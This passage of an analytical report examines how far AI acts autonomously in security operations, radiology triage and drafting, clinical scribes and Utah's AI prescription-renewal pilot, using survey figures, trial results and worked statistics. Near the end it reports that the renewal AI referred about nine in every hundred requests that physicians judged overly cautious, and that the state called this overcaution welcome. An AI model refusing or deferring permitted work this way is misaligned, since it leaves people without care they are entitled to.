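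Makers of these tools could also learn from their errors. A vendor can test a new malware signature on a large collection of harmless files before sending it to customers, and people tend to complain when they lose a message they were expecting. Nobody can run a similar test to find out whether a particular sales manager has a good reason to be in Singapore.

Automatic action caused serious problems when a mistake was hard to undo. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus, and computers in many organizations began restarting repeatedly. Microsoft's Defender can require approval before it acts on operating system folders, which guards against this kind of error.

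Language models now examine some of what the older filters let through, the harder cases in which a verdict needs context. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues about a tool the analyst's team had built to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters. The analyst was pleasantly surprised by how well the models recognized phishing. Security teams thus first let software act on its own where errors did little harm and checking was impractical, while in work that needs broader judgment they started with analysis.

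### Attackers who move within minutes

The strongest pressure to let AI act alone comes from the speed of attacks. Prophet Security cites CrowdStrike, another security vendor, on the average "breakout time" of criminal intruders, the time they take to move from their first entry to another machine. CrowdStrike's 2026 report puts the average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds.

In Prophet Security's survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average, and a thorough investigation then takes about 75 minutes, for a total of 130. AI users report cutting investigation time by about a third, which would reduce the total to about 105 minutes. Even if the investigation were instant, the 55-minute wait would still be nearly twice the average breakout time. An AI tool that starts work when the alert fires removes that wait, but if it needs approval to disable the sales manager's account, the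 intruder keeps access until someone with the authority approves it.

This comparison overstates the problem somewhat. Nearly all alerts are harmless, and analysts start with those that look serious, so a real intrusion may not wait as long as the average alert. Both companies also sell faster response. Still, no approval process can keep up with an intruder who moves on in 27 seconds.

Security teams have so far reported modest results from AI. An early 2026 survey by SOC-CMM, a scheme security teams use to assess their own maturity, covered about 200 teams. The Hacker News (2026) reports that about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% good value, while 71% reported some value or none. Use of AI agents in these teams grew by 118% over the same year.

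The contributed article, which promotes the security vendor Conifers, blames AI tools that don't share information with each other, a problem Conifers sells a product to solve. It also reports that the teams using off-the-shelf AI without customizing it, about 65% of the total, got the least value. This fits the complaint in the interviews that general models lack local context.

Other vendors' figures are far more favorable. Rapid7 reports 97% positive sentiment towards AI, and 72% of AI users in Prophet Security's survey said AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. These results don't contradict SOC-CMM's, because a team can like a tool that saves time without believing it stops more attacks.

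If security teams gain little from AI, whether they should give it more autonomy depends on the reason. More autonomy would help if people still check everything the AI produces, but it would do harm if the AI's verdicts are unreliable. The rates at which AI verdicts match those of experienced analysts suggest that unreliability is a serious problem for broad judgments. Those rates are a weaker reason to stop AI from suspending a single account for an hour, because a mistake does little harm and an administrator can reverse it.

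Teams may also give a model autonomy without deciding to. One security manager told Thurner and colleagues that this could happen when people find the model is usually right, skip a review because that is easier, and then skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

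## Medical imaging: ordering the queue and reducing second readings

Radiologists work through a queue much as security analysts do, but they still read every scan when their hospital uses triage software. If the software fails to flag a patient's scan, the patient waits longer for a diagnosis.

### What triage software may do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate class for software that sorts scans, defined in section 892.2080 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The software analyses images and notifies clinicians when one appears time-sensitive. It does not mark or point to any part of the image or remove cases from the queue, and the usual way of working "remains the default option for all cases". FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software passes on nothing from its analysis other than triage and notification. A radiologist who opens a flagged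 head scan learns that it may show bleeding, but not where the bleeding is.

Triage products either flag a scan or move it up the reading list (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*). Moving a scan changes the order of work without anyone's approval, so it is a small autonomous action. Like a spam filter, the software makes one narrow check, and most of its mistakes do little harm because the radiologist still reads the scan.

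Manufacturers must show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review. They must also describe when it may fail, such as on poor-quality images. Related device classes cover software that highlights suspicious areas or helps with a diagnosis, and the regulations state that neither kind replaces a clinician's review. American hospitals that use imaging AI only for advice are therefore partly following the terms on which manufacturers may sell it, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what hospitals would choose under different rules.

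Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2025, according to Lee and Youn's *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Its share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025, as more products appeared in other specialties. Lee and Youn say radiology leads partly because hospitals digitized images early, developers had large labelled datasets, and classifying an image is a well-defined task.

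Most of these devices do something other than triage. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA authorized the first triage device, for stroke, in 2018 and had cleared more than 87 by late 2025. Lee and Youn also caution that authorization does not mean a device is in use, since a hospital may never buy a cleared device.

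### The petition to skip review

About 96% of the authorized devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows before sale that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned for an exemption from this step for some products on 22 October 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The FDA's December notice lists four device types, including triage and notification software (FDA, 2025).

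The petition would have let a company with a clearance for one type of device sell later products of that type without review, if it met certain conditions. The company would also have decided how closely to monitor those products after sale, based on their risk. The Radiological Society of North America pointed out that the exemption would have covered entirely new products as well as small changes to existing ones. The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and refused the petition on 1 April 2026.

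Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that one of the FDA's reasons for rejecting the arguments was that a manufacturer's earlier clearance was poor evidence that its next product would be sound. For one type of device, the FDA had put on hold every submission it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance testing, and many of those manufacturers already had an authorized product.

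The FDA also rejected the petition's argument that radiologists readily notice when the software gets worse. A radiologist who disagrees with the software about one patient may not know which of them is right until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, it often takes a biopsy to find out. Having a person read every scan catches many errors but does not reliably show how often the software is wrong.

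### A worked example of the queue

The time triage saves depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. In a simplified version of the FDA researchers' model, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, at an average of 4.8 an hour. Each scan takes 10 minutes on average, though some take far longer, so the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The software flags 10% of scans, and the radiologist finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one.

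Without triage, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. If the reading time is 10 minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and idle 20%, the mean wait is 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 40 minutes. Patients wait this long despite the idle time because scans sometimes arrive in bunches.

With triage, a flagged scan first waits for the radiologist to finish any scan already being read. The radiologist is reading 80% of the time, and the current scan has 10 minutes left on average, because a new scan is more likely to arrive during a long reading than a short one. This wait therefore averages 80% of 10 minutes, or 8 minutes. The flagged scan also waits behind any flagged scans that arrived earlier. Flagged scans take up 8% of the radiologist's time, so the total wait averages 8 ÷ 0.92, or 8.7 minutes.

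An unflagged scan waits behind everything already in the queue and any flagged scans that arrive while it waits. Its mean wait is 8.7 ÷ 0.2, or 43.5 minutes. The average across all scans is still 40 minutes, because triage only shifts waiting time from some patients to others.

Now suppose the software has a recall of 90%. Of every ten patients with the condition, nine wait 8.7 minutes each and the one it misses waits 43.5. Their average wait is about 12 minutes, 28 minutes shorter than without the software, but the missed patient waits 3.5 minutes longer.

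| | Radiologist busy 80% of the time | Radiologist busy 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait without triage | 40 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Flagged scans | 8.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Unflagged scans | 43.5 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Patients with the condition, at 90% recall | 12.2 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Average saving for those patients | 27.8 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

When scans arrive half as often, the same software saves about two minutes, because there is seldom a queue to jump.

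The results also depend on how the radiologist responds to a flag. Thompson, Levine and their co-authors assumed that the radiologist immediately stops reading the current scan and turns to the flagged one. Under that assumption, flagged scans in this example would wait less than a minute and the others about 44 minutes. Radiologists may not like being interrupted, and Mastrianni and colleagues added the version in which they finish the current scan first.

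Flagging more scans makes the other patients wait longer. If the software flagged 30% of scans, the flagged ones would wait 10.5 minutes and the rest 52.6. A manufacturer can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold for a flag, but each extra false alarm then delays other patients' scans.

### Urgent conditions that the software ignores

Most triage products look for a single condition, but the queue contains patients with many different conditions. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist who reads brain scans for three emergencies: a clot blocking a major artery, a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering), and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding in the space around the brain). They gave the simulated hospital one tool for the clot and one for the subdural haemorrhage, with accuracy set to the average of FDA-cleared products.

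Patients with either of those two conditions waited less, but patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer than they would have without AI, even though the researchers had ranked that condition as more urgent than the subdural bleed. These patients benefited only when the researchers made the subdural tool more prone to false alarms. It then flagged some subarachnoid bleeds by accident, and the group eventually waited less than it would have without AI.

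In a simpler simulation with only the clot tool, clot patients benefited most when about 20% of scans without a clot raised a false alarm. At that rate, patients with a subdural bleed waited up to 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, the benefit shrank and the extra wait for subdural patients grew to about 50 minutes.

These results come from a model with one radiologist and 30-minute readings, and the researchers had no hospital data to confirm the version with several tools. They report that no earlier work had measured how long the software delays patients it moves down the queue. A manufacturer's study of the condition its software targets would not reveal this delay.

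### What happened in hospitals

The FDA researchers could test their single-tool model against records from the University of Chicago. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It compares the time from scan to first report before and after the hospital installed a triage product from Aidoc.

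During working hours, the mean time for patients who had a clot fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had predicted reductions of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. A new scan or X-ray arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during working hours, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the queue was longer and moving up it saved more time.

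The study compares two periods rather than randomly assigned patients, and the later period, which began around the end of 2019, includes the pandemic. The researchers also left out 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original set, because staff had typed in a completion time later than the report time. The confidence interval for the time saved during working hours runs from about 6 to 39 minutes. The off-hours result makes a general speed-up in the department a less likely explanation, since that should have shown up at night too.

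Results at other hospitals vary widely. Thompson and colleagues cite three other studies of suspected lung clots. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes, and the other two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that were not significant. For clots found by chance on scans taken for another reason, one study found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while another found no significant change.

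Evidence on bleeding in the brain is similarly uneven. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes two studies that put the software ahead of the radiologist. In one, the median time to report non-urgent scans that the AI flagged fell from 512 to 19 minutes, and the radiologists did not know that the software had reordered their list. In the other, radiologists could see the flags, and the results depended on where the patient came from:

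| Flagged brain scans | Mean time to report before | Mean time to report after |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 674 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Inpatients | 390 minutes | 352 minutes |
| Emergency patients | no significant change | no significant change |

Hospitals already read emergency scans quickly, so flagging them saves little time. Triage software helped most with outpatients, whose scans would otherwise have waited most of a day. A few of these patients had an unsuspected bleed. This fits the queue model, but it limits the benefit in the emergency department, where stroke patients usually arrive.

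The FDA first authorized triage software for stroke, where a faster report helps the patient only if the treatment team also acts faster. Thompson, Levine and their co-authors cite several studies that report better treatment and outcomes after hospitals adopted the software, but they noted in 2023 that the time it saves in practice remained unclear.

The accuracy of the tools varies too. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) identified 19 commercial products for detecting brain haemorrhage and found 32 published studies covering 13 of them. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, ranged from 68.2% to 99.7%. Only about a fifth of the studies were prospective, meaning planned before the data were collected. At a recall of 68%, the sick patients in the worked example would wait about 20 minutes on average instead of 12, and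 nearly a third of them would wait longer than with no software.

Many hospitals have also stopped using such tools or never started. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that many detection and triage products failed because they raised too many alerts, which radiologists lost time double-checking. Even an advisory tool has to save more time than people spend checking it.

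### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram, which is expensive given that nearly all the women are healthy. AI can also identify which mammograms need only one reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned half of 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms and half to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them. Because the trial tested triage and detection support together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the result.

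The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29% without raising the false-positive rate. If two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group, a 44% cut leaves about 1.12 readings per woman, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

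Reducing readings would not be worthwhile if the single reader missed cancers that a second would have caught. The trial tested for this with its main outcome, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one, after screening failed to detect them. Counting them requires years of follow-up, but it shows how many cases were missed, a number security teams seldom obtain.

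Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the count in January 2026:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
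| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or higher (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |

The headline in The ASCO Post overstates the first row. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI support and 93 with double reading, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse than double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out a rise of that size but did not establish a fall. The counts of invasive and larger tumours are descriptive only and were not tested statistically.

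The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031) and held across age groups and breast densities. It also held for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The published rates imply that the improvement came mainly from extra detections. Screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and about 260 in the other, while the number missed differed by only about 11. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Some of these probably have counterparts in the standard group that a later screening round will find. Others may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, and treating those would be unnecessary. Following both groups through further screening rounds would help show how many are of each kind, and Kristina Lång,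 the trial's corresponding author, has called for such studies.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram and the diagnosis was left to a person. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, because the method needs at least one human reader. But the software had more authority than the FDA's triage class allows. It decided how much human attention each case received, and it removed the second reader from most mammograms without anyone approving each decision. Reading is the core operation of a screening programme, so the claim that AI reaches analysis before core operations fits this case only loosely.

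### Reports that AI drafts

Triage shortens the wait for some patients by lengthening it for others, while faster reading shortens it for everyone. If the radiologist in the worked example took 8 minutes a scan instead of 10, the mean wait without triage would fall from 40 minutes to about 14. A modest saving on each reading can therefore shorten the average wait more than reordering the queue can. This helps explain why manufacturers are moving from software that flags a scan to software that writes the radiologist's report, much as other products draft a doctor's notes.

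In March 2026 the FDA granted breakthrough status to a chest X-ray product from the startup Cognita. In June Aidoc announced that First Read had received the same status for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. Breakthrough status gives a manufacturer more frequent contact with the agency and a prioritized review, but it does not allow sales. Palmer reported in June that neither product had authorization, but that radiology practices were already using such tools in approved research studies.

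A draft report is harder to validate than a triage flag because a flag concerns one question about a scan, while a report can describe thousands of possible findings, each with a location and severity. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and locating findings and can still invent them. She also worried that radiologists might lose expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

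A study at a Singapore hospital, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), measured how much time drafting can save. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, using software that turned the AI's findings into a draft. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

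The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of cases, so they were not simply accepting the drafts, but they added findings of their own in only 3%. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the AI rarely missed anything or the radiologists rarely looked beyond its list. The second session may also have been faster because the radiologists had seen the X-rays before, and a different computer system recorded the times in each session. The mean turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes, but it was measured from the start of a radiologist's session, so these are not patient waiting times.

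AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a smaller time saving in routine work. Radiologists who used AI drafts saved more than 63 hours of documentation, enough to reduce the shifts needed from about 79 to 67. Peer reviewers compared 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy between those written with and without the model. But the study was not randomized, and 800 reports may be too few to reveal a rise in rare, serious errors.

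The same model also screened 97,651 X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It caught 78 unexpected cases, at a sensitivity of 72.7%, which implies that it missed about 29. Its specificity was 99.9%, but the condition was so rare that false alarms, at roughly 100, still outnumbered correct flags. Radiologists can tolerate this when they read every X-ray anyway, but a hospital could not treat patients based on a flag alone.

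### Reading without a radiologist

Screening for diabetic eye disease is the clearest American exception to having a person read the image. In 2018, years before hospitals began testing AI-drafted X-ray reports, the FDA authorized software that examines photographs of the retina and tells a primary-care clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The software both analyzes the image and chooses the next step, without a specialist reading the photographs first, so it performs part of a core operation of medicine. The task is narrow, though, because the software checks one type of photograph for one disease and chooses only between referring the patient and screening again later.

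Chest X-rays are a harder case, because one image can show many conditions. Developers usually propose that software issue reports only for X-rays it classes as normal and pass the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence, includes a study in which AI had a sensitivity of 98% for abnormal X-rays and a specificity of 38%, compared with 48% and 96% for the radiologists.

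Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 600 of them normal, and uses software with those rates. The software would report 236 X-rays as normal without anyone looking at them, and 8 of those would be abnormal. Radiologists would read the other 764, so the hospital would avoid less than a quarter of its readings, and about 3% of the unchecked reports would be wrong. On a second set of X-rays in the same study, the AI's specificity was 71% and its sensitivity 95%. With those rates, the software would clear 446 of the 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them wrongly.

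The radiologists' low sensitivity makes the software look far safer than people, but part of the gap may arise because radiologists often choose not to report minor or long-standing abnormalities that don't affect treatment. A test that counts every abnormality marks these omissions as misses. For autonomous reporting, the important number is how many of the wrongly cleared patients needed treatment, which overall sensitivity does not measure.

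The review found only one study of cost, which reported a 43.7% reduction over five months, and only one comparison of turnaround times between AI and radiologists, with a mean difference of about 819 minutes. Most of that time is presumably spent waiting in a queue, since a radiologist reads a chest X-ray in a few minutes. A hospital could use AI drafts to remove much of the wait while still having a person sign every report, as long as that person examines the image.

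## The clinic: AI that drafts notes and AI that renews prescriptions

Suppose a family doctor in Utah sees a patient about her blood pressure. Software on the doctor's phone records the conversation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Later, another of the doctor's patients runs out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Instead of calling the clinic, he goes to Doctronic's website, pays $4 and answers a chatbot's questions. The AI decides a renewal is appropriate, and the prescription goes to his pharmacy without his doctor's involvement.

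American clinics quickly adopted software that drafts notes, which is analysis because the doctor decides what enters the record. Renewing a prescription is a core operation of medicine, since it determines what a patient takes. AI renewals began in one state in January 2026, under a legal waiver, and seven months later a doctor still had to approve each one.

### From the conversation to the signed note

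An AI scribe is software that drafts notes from a conversation. With the patient's agreement, it records the visit, transcribes it and writes a draft in the format that medical records use. The doctor then reads, edits and signs the draft.

A doctor can check the draft with fairly little effort because they took part in the conversation. A security analyst checking an AI's summary of an alert has to look up events they never saw.

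The drafts contain errors. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians using two products rated how often they met clinically significant inaccuracies. The average ratings were 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, close to "occasionally". The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The researchers recorded one mild safety event.

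A doctor can spot a wrong pronoun by reading the draft, but has to remember the visit to notice an omission. Suppose the patient at ten o'clock mentioned feeling dizzy when she stood up, which can mean that her dose is too high, and the draft leaves it out. A doctor who signs twenty drafts at the end of the day may not remember it. The ratings in the trial reflect only the errors that physicians noticed, so the true error rate is probably higher.

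### Minutes saved

Two randomized trials and one large cohort study have measured what scribes do to a clinician's day.

In the UCLA trial, which ran for two months from November 2024, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or their usual way of working (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025).

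The second trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but start times are assigned at random. This lets researchers compare people who have it with colleagues who are still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes the results for 66 practitioners in two states over 24 weeks.

The cohort study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, covers far more people but did not assign them at random. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 colleagues who did not, at five American academic centres between June 2023 and August 2025. It took the difference between the two groups' changes in working time as the effect of the scribe.

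| | UCLA trial | Stepped-wedge trial | Five-centre cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 1,809 with a scribe, 6,772 without |
| How much they used the scribe | DAX in 33.5% of visits, Nabla in 29.5% | 38% of notes | 32% of users had it in at least half of their visits |
| Time saved on notes | Nabla 9.5% per note; DAX no significant change | 0.36 hours a day (about 22 minutes) | 16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patient care |
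| Exhaustion or burnout | Scores improved by about 7% | Fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale | Not measured |

The 9.5% saving for Nabla is small in absolute terms. The time spent writing each note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits. But physicians used Nabla in fewer than a third of their visits. If it made no difference to the rest, it saved about 78 seconds each time they used it.

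In the cohort, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes per eight hours of patient care, well above the average. But people who find a tool helpful tend to use it more, so reluctant users might not save as much if they were pushed to use a scribe more often.

Saving time on notes did not clearly shorten the working day. In the cohort, total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, or about 3%, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. In the stepped-wedge trial, clinicians did half an hour less of such work per day, but the result was no longer significant without the top 3% of daily observations.

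Rotenstein and colleagues also found that clinicians with a scribe had about half a visit more per week. Unadjusted weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, so the extra visits reflect a smaller decline among adopters.

### Why clinics adopted scribes for such small savings

UCLA Health says thousands of American healthcare facilities already use scribes. Uptake was uneven across the five centres in the cohort, ranging from 7% of the clinicians reported on at Mass General Brigham to 64% at Yale New Haven, although Yale reported on only 121 people. Clinicians who have a scribe also do not always use it. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* emphasizes that 32% of users had a scribe in at least half of their visits. That is a share of all 1,809 adopters, including 452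 whose use the researchers could not measure. Among those with known use, the share is 43%.

Money explains little of the uptake. The additional visits in the cohort study brought in an estimated $167 a month per clinician at Medicare rates, so a scribe that costs more has to pay for itself in some other way, possibly through billing. Diagnostic codes on bills became more accurate in the stepped-wedge trial, though Consultant360 gives no figure for what that was worth.

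Relief from tiresome work is a better candidate. Both trials found less exhaustion, and the UCLA physicians felt that scribes let them engage better with patients. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the cohort study, said the modest time savings were unlikely to fully account for the fall in burnout seen in earlier research. Typing while a patient talks may be tiring out of proportion to the time it takes. But participants knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may report feeling better for that reason alone.

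A scribe is also easy to try. A doctor who dislikes a draft can delete it and write the note by hand. Doctors still sign the notes, so the clinic doesn't need to change who is responsible for them. Fewer than one in ten patients in the UCLA trial declined to be recorded. None of the three studies tested whether this low risk caused the fast uptake, but few clinics would have accepted such small savings from a product that could harm patients directly.

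### Utah's waiver and its list of drugs

A renewal has no such safeguard once it reaches the pharmacy, and the law ordinarily forbids AI from issuing one. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived state and federal requirements for Doctronic, and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene. AI prescribing therefore arrived late partly because of the law, as imaging software did, so the delay is weaker evidence of what clinics would choose.

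Utah calls its waiver "regulatory mitigation", which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as giving a company flexibility in how it satisfies a state rule, or setting the rule aside for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension.

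Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals. It also will not discipline a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. The company does not have to keep a medical record of each renewal for the patient, though telehealth providers normally must. Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy law still applies.

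The AI may renew 192 listed drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, depression and diabetes. It can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

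The state applied the last exclusion loosely. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Patients need blood tests to use either safely, as Azra Bihorac's essay *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out.

The patient proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. It refers unclear cases to a physician, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time. The system can refuse to renew even a normally eligible drug, as it did for the reporter in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*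 (2026), whom it sent to a video consultation.

### Three phases

The agreement relaxes human control in three phases:

- In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This covers the first 250 patients.
- In phase two, the AI sends renewals itself, and physicians review every one afterwards. This covers the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase three, physicians review a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

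The AI therefore acts after human approval in phase one and acts alone in the other two phases.

Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describe a stricter first phase, in which physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. The drug list has nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 reviews instead of 250. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases, while the agreement requires a review of all of them.

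The company told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that it expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The latest firm report of the pilot's status is from Fierce Healthcare, which found it still in phase one seven months after the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for regular public reports that give a pilot's current phase and the dates of any change.

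Volumes have been low. Utahns made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that the Utah public broadcaster KUER published and Nonalgorithmic cited. The company's co-founder told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

### The first five months of results

In May the state released a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, though the company usually cites 97%.

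Both figures come from the same reviews. In the other 9% of recommended renewals, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and was usually satisfied with what the AI had gathered. The 97% is the share of renewals that at least one physician accepted.

| Of every 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
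| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information and the second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought that was right | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought that was overly cautious | 9 |

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the cases in which the first physician had disagreed. If a second physician had also checked the 66 renewals the first one agreed with, they would probably have rejected some, and the share approved by both could not have exceeded 91%. So 91% is the better estimate of how often a single doctor with the same information would have signed the renewal.

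Neither figure measures whether the renewals were safe. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient's kidney function had declined without his knowledge, the AI and both reviewers would have missed it. Doctronic itself also rated the risk of the early disagreements and put none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot.

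The AI was also too cautious in nearly a third of the cases it referred. In the data sheet, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but also turn some correct referrals into wrong approvals. A radiology department faces the same tradeoff when it changes the threshold on its triage software.

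### The rule of three

Even if physicians had reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors, the AI could still make mistakes, because 250 cases may have been too few to include one.

By the rule of three, if the AI makes no errors in n independent cases, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. For 250 renewals, that limit is about 1.2%. If the true rate were 1.2%, the chance of no errors in 250 renewals would be 0.988^250, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower.

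An error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 wrong renewals in every 20,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Sending a patient another month of an antihistamine he no longer needs does almost no harm, but renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed could kill him. Physicians would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding a fatal error to rule out a fatal error rate above one in 10,000.

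A review of the first 250 patients would also be spread over 192 drugs, with little more than one patient per drug. The version reported in the press, with 250 renewals in each class, would give each class an upper limit of 1.2%, but the blood-thinner class includes five drugs, and one or two of them might account for most of its 250 cases.

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the company doesn't change the AI in the meantime, which is unlikely over a year.

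KUER's data, as relayed by Nonalgorithmic, include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If physicians had reviewed 600 renewals, the rate would be 2.2%, with an upper limit of nearly 4%. A safety concern doesn't mean a patient was harmed, and Doctronic has reported no adverse events. But a record with 13 such cases cannot support an error rate as low as 1.2%.

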